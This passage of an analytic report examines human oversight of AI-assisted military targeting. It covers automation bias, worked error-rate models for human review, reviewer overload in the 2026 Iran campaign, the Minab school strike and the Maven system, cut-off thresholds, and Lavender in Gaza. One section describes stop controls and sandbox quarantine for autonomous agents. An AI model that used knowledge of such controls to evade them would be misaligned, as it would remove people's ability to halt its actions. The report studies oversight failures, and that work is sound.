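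One possible remedy is to have the software explain its advice. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the farm road example, a fluent paragraph on why the vehicle resembles a launcher could make the officer more confident without adding any evidence.

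More accurate software can make reviewers less alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when their software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a hundred correct labels has little reason to examine the next one closely. This is one reason to include deliberately wrong recommendations in training, so that crews see failures before they matter. Hawley similarly recommends "tough cases" over the rote drills that dominated Patriot training before 2003.

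Long use of a system may also affect people's judgement when they work without it. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the experimenters removed it. If analysts respond the same way, a colleague who has spent months looking at Maven's labels may be a poor independent check on a new label, even without having seen it.

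### When review reduces errors

Whether a human check helps depends on how often the reviewer corrects the machine and how often the reviewer spoils a right answer. In a yes/no task, such as deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher, three rates are enough to work this out:

- *p* is the probability that the system's recommendation is right.
- *a* is the rate at which the reviewer accepts wrong recommendations.
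- *b* is the rate at which the reviewer rejects right ones.

Without review, the error rate is 1 − *p*. With review, errors come from two sources. The reviewer rejects a right recommendation in *p·b* of all cases and accepts a wrong one in (1 − *p*)*·a*. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right one. Review therefore reduces errors only if

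*p·b* + (1 − *p*)*·a* < 1 − *p*,

which simplifies to

*p·b* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer introduces an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer removes one.

Suppose the system is right 95 percent of the time, and the officer accepts 80 percent of its wrong recommendations and rejects 5 percent of its right ones. On average, 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the officer catches 10 of them but also rejects 47.5 of the 950 right ones. The officer's review therefore raises the number of errors from 50 to 87.5.

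| System is right | Reviewer accepts wrong advice | Reviewer rejects right advice | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 5% | 50 | 87.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 5% | 50 | 57.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 2% | 50 | 29 |
| 70% | 80% | 5% | 300 | 275 |

Even an officer who catches four out of five mistakes makes the results slightly worse by also rejecting one in twenty correct recommendations. The inattentive officer from the first row improves the results when the system is right only 70 percent of the time, because there are more mistakes to catch and fewer correct recommendations to reject. As a system improves, its reviewer has to become more accurate too. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that the reviewer may instead become less attentive, and reviewing many targets quickly could have the same effect.

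Officers who are told to be more suspicious will reject more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones. An officer who rejected one recommendation in ten at random would reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than half the time. To accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, officers need evidence that helps them tell the two apart, such as video or data from a second sensor.

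The West Point percentages can't be used directly in this formula, because the experiment counted only people who switched, while *a* includes every wrong recommendation the reviewer accepts, even if the reviewer had already made the same mistake. The accuracy *p* must also be measured on the recommendations that reach the reviewer. For a Patriot crew deciding whether to stop an engagement, that accuracy was nine out of eleven, and the tiny error rate per flight would have been badly misleading.

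The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad, but few commanders would accept that striking a lorry driver is no worse than letting a launcher get away. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to strike, with the same rates as in the first row. Review then prevents 10 wrongful strikes but causes 47.5 missed targets, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 4.75 times as bad as a missed target. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad, and one unit is the harm from one missed target, review reduces total harm from 1,000 units to 847.5, even though it increases the total number of errors. Review is still poor protection, since 40 of the 50 wrongful strikes go ahead.

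The ratio varies with the situation. A missed launcher may fire on a crowded port, and a missed missile may sink a ship. When failing to fire could kill as many people as firing wrongly, the ratio is close to one, and this reviewer would do more harm than good.

The result also reverses when the system advises against a strike. Over 1,000 such recommendations, with the same error rates, an officer who can reject the advice and order a strike finds 10 real targets that the system missed but also orders 47.5 wrongful strikes. If a wrongful strike is again 20 times as bad as a missed target, the total harm rises from 50 units to 990. A force that weighs the two errors this way could let one officer's doubt cancel a strike, but require fresh evidence before anyone strikes something the system has not recommended. The Patriot crews needed someone who could cancel an engagement, while the crew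 of the Vincennes needed a reason to check the altitude again before treating a climbing aircraft as an attacker.

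## Review when decisions come fast and in large numbers

An officer who gives the software's advice the right weight still needs time to review it, and there may be too little time for two reasons. More proposals may arrive than the available people can examine, or the system may work at machine speed, taking its next step before a person could review the last one. Extra staff help only with the first problem, because ten people can examine ten targets at once. When a system acts every second, even the quickest reviewer would finish too late.

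### Too many proposals for the reviewers

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and a proper review of each takes 30 minutes. Reviewing them all properly would take 500 hours of work. Twenty people each working one 12-hour shift supply 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target without breaks. If 2 percent of the proposals are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, ten wrong targets pass review that day.

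The daily average overstates how much time reviewers have for each proposal during busy hours. If ten reviewers are on duty and half of the day's 1,000 proposals arrive within four hours, they have 4.8 minutes for each of those proposals.

A large number of proposals shortens reviews only when a commander wants to act on the whole list and has no more people to review it. The same twenty people could spend 30 minutes on each proposal, examine 480 and leave the other 520 alone. The force would hit fewer targets, and some launchers would drive away before anyone got to them. With 42 reviewers, it could examine all 1,000 for 30 minutes each. The 14.4 minutes per review are therefore partly a choice about how many wrongful strikes to risk.

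Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Checking targets is a different task, but if the software is right 98 times in 100, its errors are almost as rare as the tools were in the second case.

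Software that speeds up one step of a decision can shift the overload to a later step. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes an American process in which a lawyer advises the commander after others have listed the targets and matched them with munitions. If software speeds up those earlier steps, the lawyer has more cases to review in the same amount of time.

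People with too much to review sometimes stop using the software. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, says in an interview that the programme's first algorithms, sent to Somalia, flagged everything in view and that the analysts quickly abandoned them (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). Years later, an officer using much better software described agreeing with it in a steady rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." (quoted from Manson's book in Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). The quotation shows that the officer was working fast, but not whether the officer was wrong to accept.

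### The reported pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the news report *US Reveals Epic Fury*. US Central Command put the total for the first ten days at more than 5,000, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Park estimates in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the pace then settled at 300 to 500 a day. The White House reported 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Subtracting Central Command's ten-day figure from that total leaves about 8,000 for the last four weeks, or just under 300 a day.

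All of these are counts of targets struck. Figures for proposed targets are much vaguer. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the Maven Smart System suggested hundreds of targets. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Those figures describe its capacity, not how many targets officers received or approved. There is no public figure for approved targets. If a system proposed 3,000 targets, officers approved 1,200 of them and aircraft struck 1,000, someone who knew only the last number couldn't tell how selective the officers had been.

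Another reason the first day's total is a poor guide to review time is that US forces were working from a target list Central Command had long maintained, as Park notes. Analysts may have examined many of the targets months or years earlier. Targets added during the war would be a better guide, because staff had to identify and validate each one and plan the attack while the fighting went on. An old list can also be out of date, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

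It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but Manson told Hendrix in an interview that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". The later rises and falls have plausible explanations unrelated to software: long-range missiles were scarce, Iran's air defences weakened, and crews needed rest.

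In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps, helped by Maven, passed Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The table applies the hypothetical staff of twenty to each volume. It does not show how long American officers actually spend on each decision, because the armed forces have not published their real staffing.

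| Proposals to review | Reviewer time available | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 267 in a day | 240 hours | 54 minutes |
| 1,000 in a day | 240 hours | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 in a day | 240 hours | 2.9 minutes |
| 1,000 in an hour, all twenty on duty | 20 hours | 1.2 minutes |

### Systems that act before a review ends

A system that takes one action a second takes 300 during a five-minute review. If the reviewer finds that the first action was a mistake, the other 299 have already happened, and some may have built on it. People can't approve actions one by one at that speed, but they can set limits beforehand, monitor the system while it runs, and stop it.

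The US military has had air defence systems that can engage targets automatically since it deployed Patriot and Aegis in the 1980s, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. Human judgement goes into switching on the automatic mode and choosing its settings. AI agents that run cyber operations pose the same problem for oversight, but they can take a much wider range of actions.

Stopping a system takes time too. Suppose a fault takes 60 seconds to appear on a supervisor's screen, the supervisor needs 30 seconds to decide, and the stop command takes 10 seconds to work. At one action a second, the system would take 100 more actions before it halted. A rule that it must wait for approval after every 20 actions would pause it after at most 20, even if the supervisor had not noticed the fault. Supervisors still need the stop command for faults that no one foresaw when setting the limits.

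In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that staff had not acted on 97 automatic emails that pointed to the fault before the market opened. It also faulted the firm for having no control to block orders once its total exposure passed a set limit. Knight's staff had no practised way to stop the trading.

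Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reach a similar conclusion for companies and public bodies. They argue that a responsible official could deploy an agent that acts without step-by-step approval only if there were measures to limit and revoke its authority. One product they describe confines each agent to an isolated part of a computer, and separate hardware can quarantine the agent if it tries to leave. Using separate hardware helps because a stop control on the agent's own machine may fail along with the agent. Revoking an agent's authority does not undo its past actions, so irreversible actions, such as firing a missile, need stricter limits beforehand.

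### Whether speed frees time for judgement

Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that precise target identification is worthless if the volume of targets, the pace and the incentives leave people too little time to catch errors. Manson reports that the people building the Maven Smart System counted six points in the decision loop where a person took part. By her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing the person at three of them and turning the person into a supervisor at a fourth. Defense One infers from the Minab strike that targeting was moving faster than validation. But the building had become a school years earlier, so wartime pace can explain at most why nobody caught the error at the last moment.

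Supporters reply that the software mostly saves clerical work. Their best argument is Cukor's estimate that staff once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in May 2026 that the Maven team had built tools to "amplify human judgment" (Stanley, 2026). After an early exercise, an Army colonel said AI had cut the time needed for a decision from as much as five hours to one and made the decision more accurate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. Faster analysis might also prevent deaths. In 2021, a US drone strike in which Maven was not involved killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later asserted that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner, but he offered no test of this claim.

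Both sides can be right, depending on how many targets each officer has to handle. If Cukor's percentages apply to a single target that takes an officer an hour, the officer spends about 58 minutes gathering data and 2 analysing it. Suppose software cuts the gathering to 8 minutes. An officer who still has an hour for the target can then spend 52 minutes analysing it, but one who has to handle six targets an hour still has only 2 minutes to analyse each. The second officer makes six times as many decisions as before, so if the error rate per target stays the same, wrongful strikes also rise sixfold.

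Commanders' statements suggest that they want to use much of the time the software saves to make decisions faster. Admiral Cooper praised it for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and the Army hopes to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. Stanley reported four times as many users and eight times as much AI data consumed each day, or twice as much data per user. That increase could mean that users are making better-informed decisions or that they are making more of them.

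Data on actual reviews could settle much of this. Minutes per target would show whether officers have enough time, provided the figure includes the busiest hours and excludes time a file spends waiting in a queue. Refusal rates would show whether officers use their authority, though a rate near zero could mean either that the software is excellent or that officers aren't checking its proposals. The share of errors caught is the most informative measure and the hardest to obtain, since someone has to know which proposals were wrong. Airports deal with this by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. A force could do the same with known wrong targets, as long as the software made it impossible to send them to a firing unit. The critics would be right about that force if officers caught a smaller share of these targets as the minutes per target fell, while its supporters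 would have the better case if the share held steady.

No armed force appears to publish any of these figures. The best-known number for review time, a disputed 20 seconds in Gaza, comes from press reports. Manson told Hendrix that judging whether decisions are hasty would require the US military to disclose how long each one takes and how many sources corroborate each target. This information may not be hard to collect, since the system's defenders told her that it tags every piece of data and makes each step traceable. American legislators have had to ask for much more basic facts. In a letter quoted by Common Dreams, a group led by Representative Sara Jacobs asked whether people review AI output at all and "at what point". According to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, even senior members of the responsible committees did not know how the military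 was using AI against Iran.

### Remedies for overload

A force that cannot review every case thoroughly can sort cases by risk and spend more time where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 proposals are easy, such as isolated desert radars, and 0.5 percent of these are wrong. The other 200 are near homes or rest on a single source, and 8 percent of these are wrong, so there are still 20 errors in total. If the twenty reviewers spend 6 minutes on each easy case, they have 48 minutes for each hard one. If they then catch a quarter of the errors among the easy cases and three quarters among the hard ones, 7 wrong targets get through instead of 10.

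The gain depends on sorting proposals correctly. A school that an old database lists as part of a military base looks like an easy case. If the software that proposed the target also rates its risk, the same error can produce the wrong proposal and send it to the short queue. It would be safer to sort by criteria that don't depend on that software, such as the age of the latest image or the distance to the nearest building that civilians might use.

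Random sampling can test whether the easy cases are in fact easy. Checking 80 of the 800 thoroughly, at half an hour each, would take 40 hours, a sixth of the available time. This would catch few errors, because only 4 of the 800 are wrong and the sample would contain none of them on about two days in three. Over a month, though, the force would check 2,400 cases and could expect to find about 12 errors. If it found 60, it would know that it had been sorting badly. Sampling is better at revealing poor sorting than at preventing mistaken strikes, because the force can't undo strikes it has already carried out.

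A second reviewer catches some of the errors the first one misses. If each independently catches half, together they catch three quarters, and 5 of the 20 wrong targets get through. With the same staff, though, each reviewer has only 7.2 minutes per target, half the time available for a single review. Two reviews then catch more errors than one only if each reviewer still catches more than 29 percent. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved the target may also add much less than calculated here.

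Breast screening provides evidence on using two reviewers, because many programmes have two doctors read every X-ray. A 2001 review by Dinnes and colleagues found that a second reader increased the number of cancers detected. Calling back every woman flagged by either reader led to more false alarms, but having the readers resolve their disagreements, or asking a third reader, reduced them. For targeting, this suggests putting a strike on hold whenever either reviewer objects and sending the disagreement to someone with time to examine it. Unlike radiologists, who later learn from biopsies which reader was right, target reviewers often don't find out.

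Mandatory delays are simpler to impose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they followed an AI's advice about meals, including a wait before the advice appeared. Taken together, these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, although participants disliked them. A delay before the yellow box appears on an analyst's screen might have a similar effect, since the analyst would have to look at the video first.

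A delay before a strike can spread a burst of proposals over quieter hours or give a second sensor time to pass over the site. It doesn't help a staff that is overloaded all day, because it adds no reviewer time. It also doesn't help if people misunderstand what happens when it ends, as with the Patriot launchers on standby in 2003. It would be safer to cancel every strike at the end of the delay unless someone approves it again. Waiting usually does little harm when the target is a fixed building, but if the target is a launcher about to fire, the commander has to decide in advance who may shorten the delay and on what evidence.

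## Intelligence triage: what the reviewer never sees

Intelligence triage sorts and ranks incoming information so that people see only part of it, in a chosen order. Armed forces need it because they collect more than people can review, such as the drone video that led the Pentagon to set up Project Maven. But triage settles part of the decision before an officer opens a target file. Even an officer with extra time to read the file carefully sees only what earlier steps put into it.

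### How sorting narrows a decision

Sorting starts with which data sources are connected to the software. Information from an unconnected source can't appear on anyone's screen, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. An officer looking at a map built from 179 sources, for example, can't tell that a 180th was never connected.

Information also goes out of date. If 2 percent of the buildings on a target list change use each year, about 18 percent of the entries will be wrong after ten years without an update. On a map, a ten-year-old entry can look the same as one from last week. A model's confidence score is little help, because it typically measures how well a picture matches a label. A sharp old photograph of a barracks gets a high score even if the building is now a clinic.

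Ranking then determines what people look at. Suppose software scores 10,000 sites and the staff have time for the top 500. Pictures taken after strikes may reveal mistakes among the 500, but mistakes among the other 9,500 stay hidden unless someone samples them. Ranking by military value also doesn't move doubtful records down the list. If an old entry describes a school as a naval headquarters, the software ranks it as a naval headquarters. Information that should stop a strike may rank low. A search for missile activity would place a report of children at a compound's gate near the bottom, even though the report matters a great deal to anyone about to attack the compound.

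A confidence score can also hide how few sources are behind it. Suppose a building is initially equally likely to be military or civilian, and three reports describe it as military, each from a source that is right 90 percent of the time. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so together they raise the odds that the building is military to 729 to 1, and the chance of a mistake is one in 730. If the second and third reports copy the first, the odds are 9 to 1 and the chance of a mistake is one in ten. Software that wrongly treats the three as independent would show 99.9 percent confidence when the correct figure is 90 percent.

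Officers who see three reports on Maven's single display can't tell whether the reports came from three sources or one unless they can trace each one to its origin.

The same applies to human reviewers. An analyst who looks up the building in the database the software used is only rereading the first report. Additional reviewers who rely on the same wrong entry will miss the same error. An independent check needs evidence from another source, such as a fresh satellite image or a search of public websites.

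### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis by Just Security, counts three missiles and between 170 and 264 pupils present. A UN fact-finding mission counted two missiles. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary American investigation had found the United States responsible. The US military has publicly acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base, according to Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties.

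Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the lowest, which includes 120 children. The UN mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars also gives at least 157 dead, with at least 95 wounded. The Iranian authorities put the total at 168, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), while The New York Times cites Iranian officials as saying that at least 175 died. Iranian state media gave the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, which may come from mistaking the total killed, given elsewhere as 168, for the number of children.

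The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show a barrier separating it from the base, built sometime between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the site gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. It also reports an outdoor play area on Google Earth from 2017. The naval installation remained fewer than 100 yards away, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

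These changes never reached the official target record. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. The entry still marked the building as military when it reached Central Command, and officers there used the old data to create the coordinates for the strike.

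One analyst had noticed the changes years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office had pointed to long-standing deficiencies.

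The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, all of which existed by 2017. The imagery's age would then explain less than it seems to, and a person or program still needed to check whether the picture matched the label.

Stale records caused similar errors long before Maven. In 1999 the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

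### The dispute over AI's part

Officials initially told The New York Times in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame for the mistake, but that a common wartime human error was more likely. The Washington Post reported the same day that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post's sources did not know whether the school was among the hundreds of locations that planners added in the last weeks before the war. A former senior defence official thought it had probably already been on an older list.

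A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists for missing changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. When these accounts appeared, the formal investigation, which was to interview everyone from planners to the crews who carried out the strike, had only just begun (Michigan Public, 2026).

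In July the focus moved from the people who kept the records to those who used them. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and prompted users to re-verify the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

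In September, a Bloomberg report based on people involved in the internal review brought AI back into the dispute. According to EconoTimes' summary, these sources said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. They also said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026).

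Some of those staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's summary of American press reports. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, each side assumed checking the records was the other's job. The accounts are also hard to reconcile with the July reports of ignored warnings, unless the warnings appeared in different software or reached different people.

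On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a human had made the final call. This was his own assessment, since the Pentagon had published no findings. It is consistent with Bloomberg's account, which described Maven as informing a human decision. However, a person who makes the final call can still rely too heavily on a recommendation.

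Most of the accounts are consistent with each other. The wrong label originated with people, and the software then passed it on with a recommendation attached. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that asking whether AI mistook a school for a military site is too narrow, because AI can amplify an existing failure without creating it. Bloomberg's sources probably deserve more weight than the officials who spoke in March, since they had seen more of the review. But nearly all the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and none of it shows whether the officers would have looked harder at the site if Maven had not recommended it.

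The review might settle this. The investigating officer submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, who have repeatedly asked to see it. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that, in October, senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

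### What each condition of oversight would have caught

Better information would probably have saved the school. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the building from the target list if they had known it was a school. The analyst's 2019 note contained the facts they needed, so a working link between two databases might have been enough to get the building removed.

An independent check would probably have worked too. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with satellite pictures from another agency, the NGA. Reuters found that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The US military also has a formal step, target vetting, that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but commanders may skip it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it would be unthinkable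 on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command used vetting.

More time would have helped only if staff had used it to look for new evidence, because another hour with the same record would have led to the same approval. The school stood on the site of a known base, and reviewers normally recheck such planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But re-verifying old intelligence takes time, so a shortage of time matters a good deal if Cohen's sources are right about expediency. Commanders could have postponed this one strike on a fixed building for a day with little military disadvantage.

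Lawyers review targets and senior commanders approve them, so both had formal authority to refuse. But the lawyers had no reason to object to a building that the file described as military, and the commanders were allowed to ignore the warnings. Under a stricter rule, a record past a certain age would block a strike until somebody confirmed the record with new evidence. Commanders in a hurry would then have to find someone willing to sign for the confirmation.

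Feedback on this strike would have come too late for the school, but feedback on earlier ones might have prompted corrections to the database. Target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's summary. After Minab, the military again learned slowly. In the third and final stage of a normal damage assessment, analysts examine all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened. By early July nobody had ordered that stage, Cohen reports, and Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers while strikes on Iran continued. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but Cohen's sources thought both could have gone ahead at once.

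It is also hard to learn how AI affects strikes if nobody records which strikes involved it. After an investigation of a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars (2026). Maven's defenders say the platform makes every step traceable. Both statements can be true only if the traces exist but nobody connects them to strike records. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

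### Whether AI could have prevented the strike

Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts and compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The military already had computer-vision software for such comparisons, but staff commonly ran it only after a human reviewer had flagged something odd.

Running the comparison on every target would remove that problem, but the result would depend on which images the software compared. Images from 2013 and 2026 would differ by a wall, three entrances and a sports field, while images from 2019 and 2026 would show almost no change to the school because the conversion was complete by 2019. The older image must come from the time when someone last had good grounds for the military label.

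The software would also raise false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 listed targets have become civilian buildings, and the software flags 4 of them along with 10 percent of the other 995. Reviewers would have about 104 flags to examine, which would take 52 hours at half an hour each. That is less than a quarter of the 240 hours the hypothetical staff of twenty can work in a day. Finding four schools or clinics would be worth that effort. These rates are invented, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published real ones for its software.

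An analyst had found the changes in Minab in 2019, so the failure was not only one of detection. A computer's flag can end up in an unconnected tool as easily as an analyst's note can, and commanders in a hurry can bypass it, as they reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data.

Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

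Public information is valuable here because it comes from outside the military's databases, although an enemy could list a missile depot online as a school. Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. Unless a person fixes the entry there, the wrong label remains for the next user, who may be using other software.

The new checks could also encourage the overreliance that Bloomberg's sources described. If staff trusted Maven to flag stale records before it was set up to do so, they now have more reason to treat a missing flag as clearance. In the example above, the checks fail to flag one of the five civilian buildings. If reviewers could see the date of the latest image and the name of the person who last confirmed the building's use, they would have something to check when no flag appears.

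Evidence that more AI reduces civilian harm is also thin. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Central Command could test its new checks on the target list as it stood on 27 February. Analysts would first use only fresh evidence to identify buildings on the list that had become civilian. The command could then count how many of those buildings the software flagged, and how many flags led an officer to remove a building from the list.

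## Thresholds and permissions set before the review

Even when target files are accurate and up to date, somebody has to define who counts as a combatant and how many civilian deaths an officer may accept in one strike. When software scores people or buildings, somebody also has to choose the cut-off score for putting them on the target list. Each of these choices can determine the outcome of thousands of cases, and the officer who later reviews a single file usually has no power to change them.

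### How a cut-off changes a target list

Suppose software scores each of the 500,000 adults in a territory from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble known fighters, and 20,000 of those adults really are fighters. The table shows who ends up on the list at three cut-off scores.

| Cut-off | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Mistaken share of the list | Mistaken share of the names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
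| 90 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | – |
| 80 | 14,000 | 4,000 | 22% | 38% |
| 70 | 17,000 | 13,000 | 43% | 75% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 triples the length of the list and more than quadruples the share of names on it that are mistakes. At 70, the software wrongly lists fewer than 3 percent of civilians, but they make up almost half the list because civilians outnumber fighters 24 to 1 in this example. An officer who has heard that the system is 90 percent accurate will greatly underestimate the mistakes in the list produced at 70, because that figure describes the list produced at 90.

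Redefining who counts as a combatant can change the reported error rate without changing the list. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 civilians on the first list are police officers or rescue workers who work for the armed group's government. If the force starts counting them as fighters, its reported error rate falls from 10 to 6 percent.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed accounts of such choices come from the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Israel's Gospel system helps create target profiles of fixed sites such as buildings, and its Lavender system helps create profiles of people, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute. Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence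 officers.

The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system 90 percent accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was male. An examination of the expected civilian deaths still followed. The check on sex could not catch a wrongly marked man, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

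At an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. The real number could be higher, because the rate came from one sample and the cut-off kept changing. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The definition of a Hamas operative also varied, and when it widened, Lavender flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had already included civil defence workers.

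Fairly junior people made some of these choices. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names in a day, on his own initiative, to software that tracked when people came home. He did so because the number of attacks had dropped. A reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name would need almost seven hours to check them all.

Two sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect in the first weeks and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. B. said the limit for junior suspects fell from 15 to five and later rose again.

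The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. In a reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is a militant. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each target.

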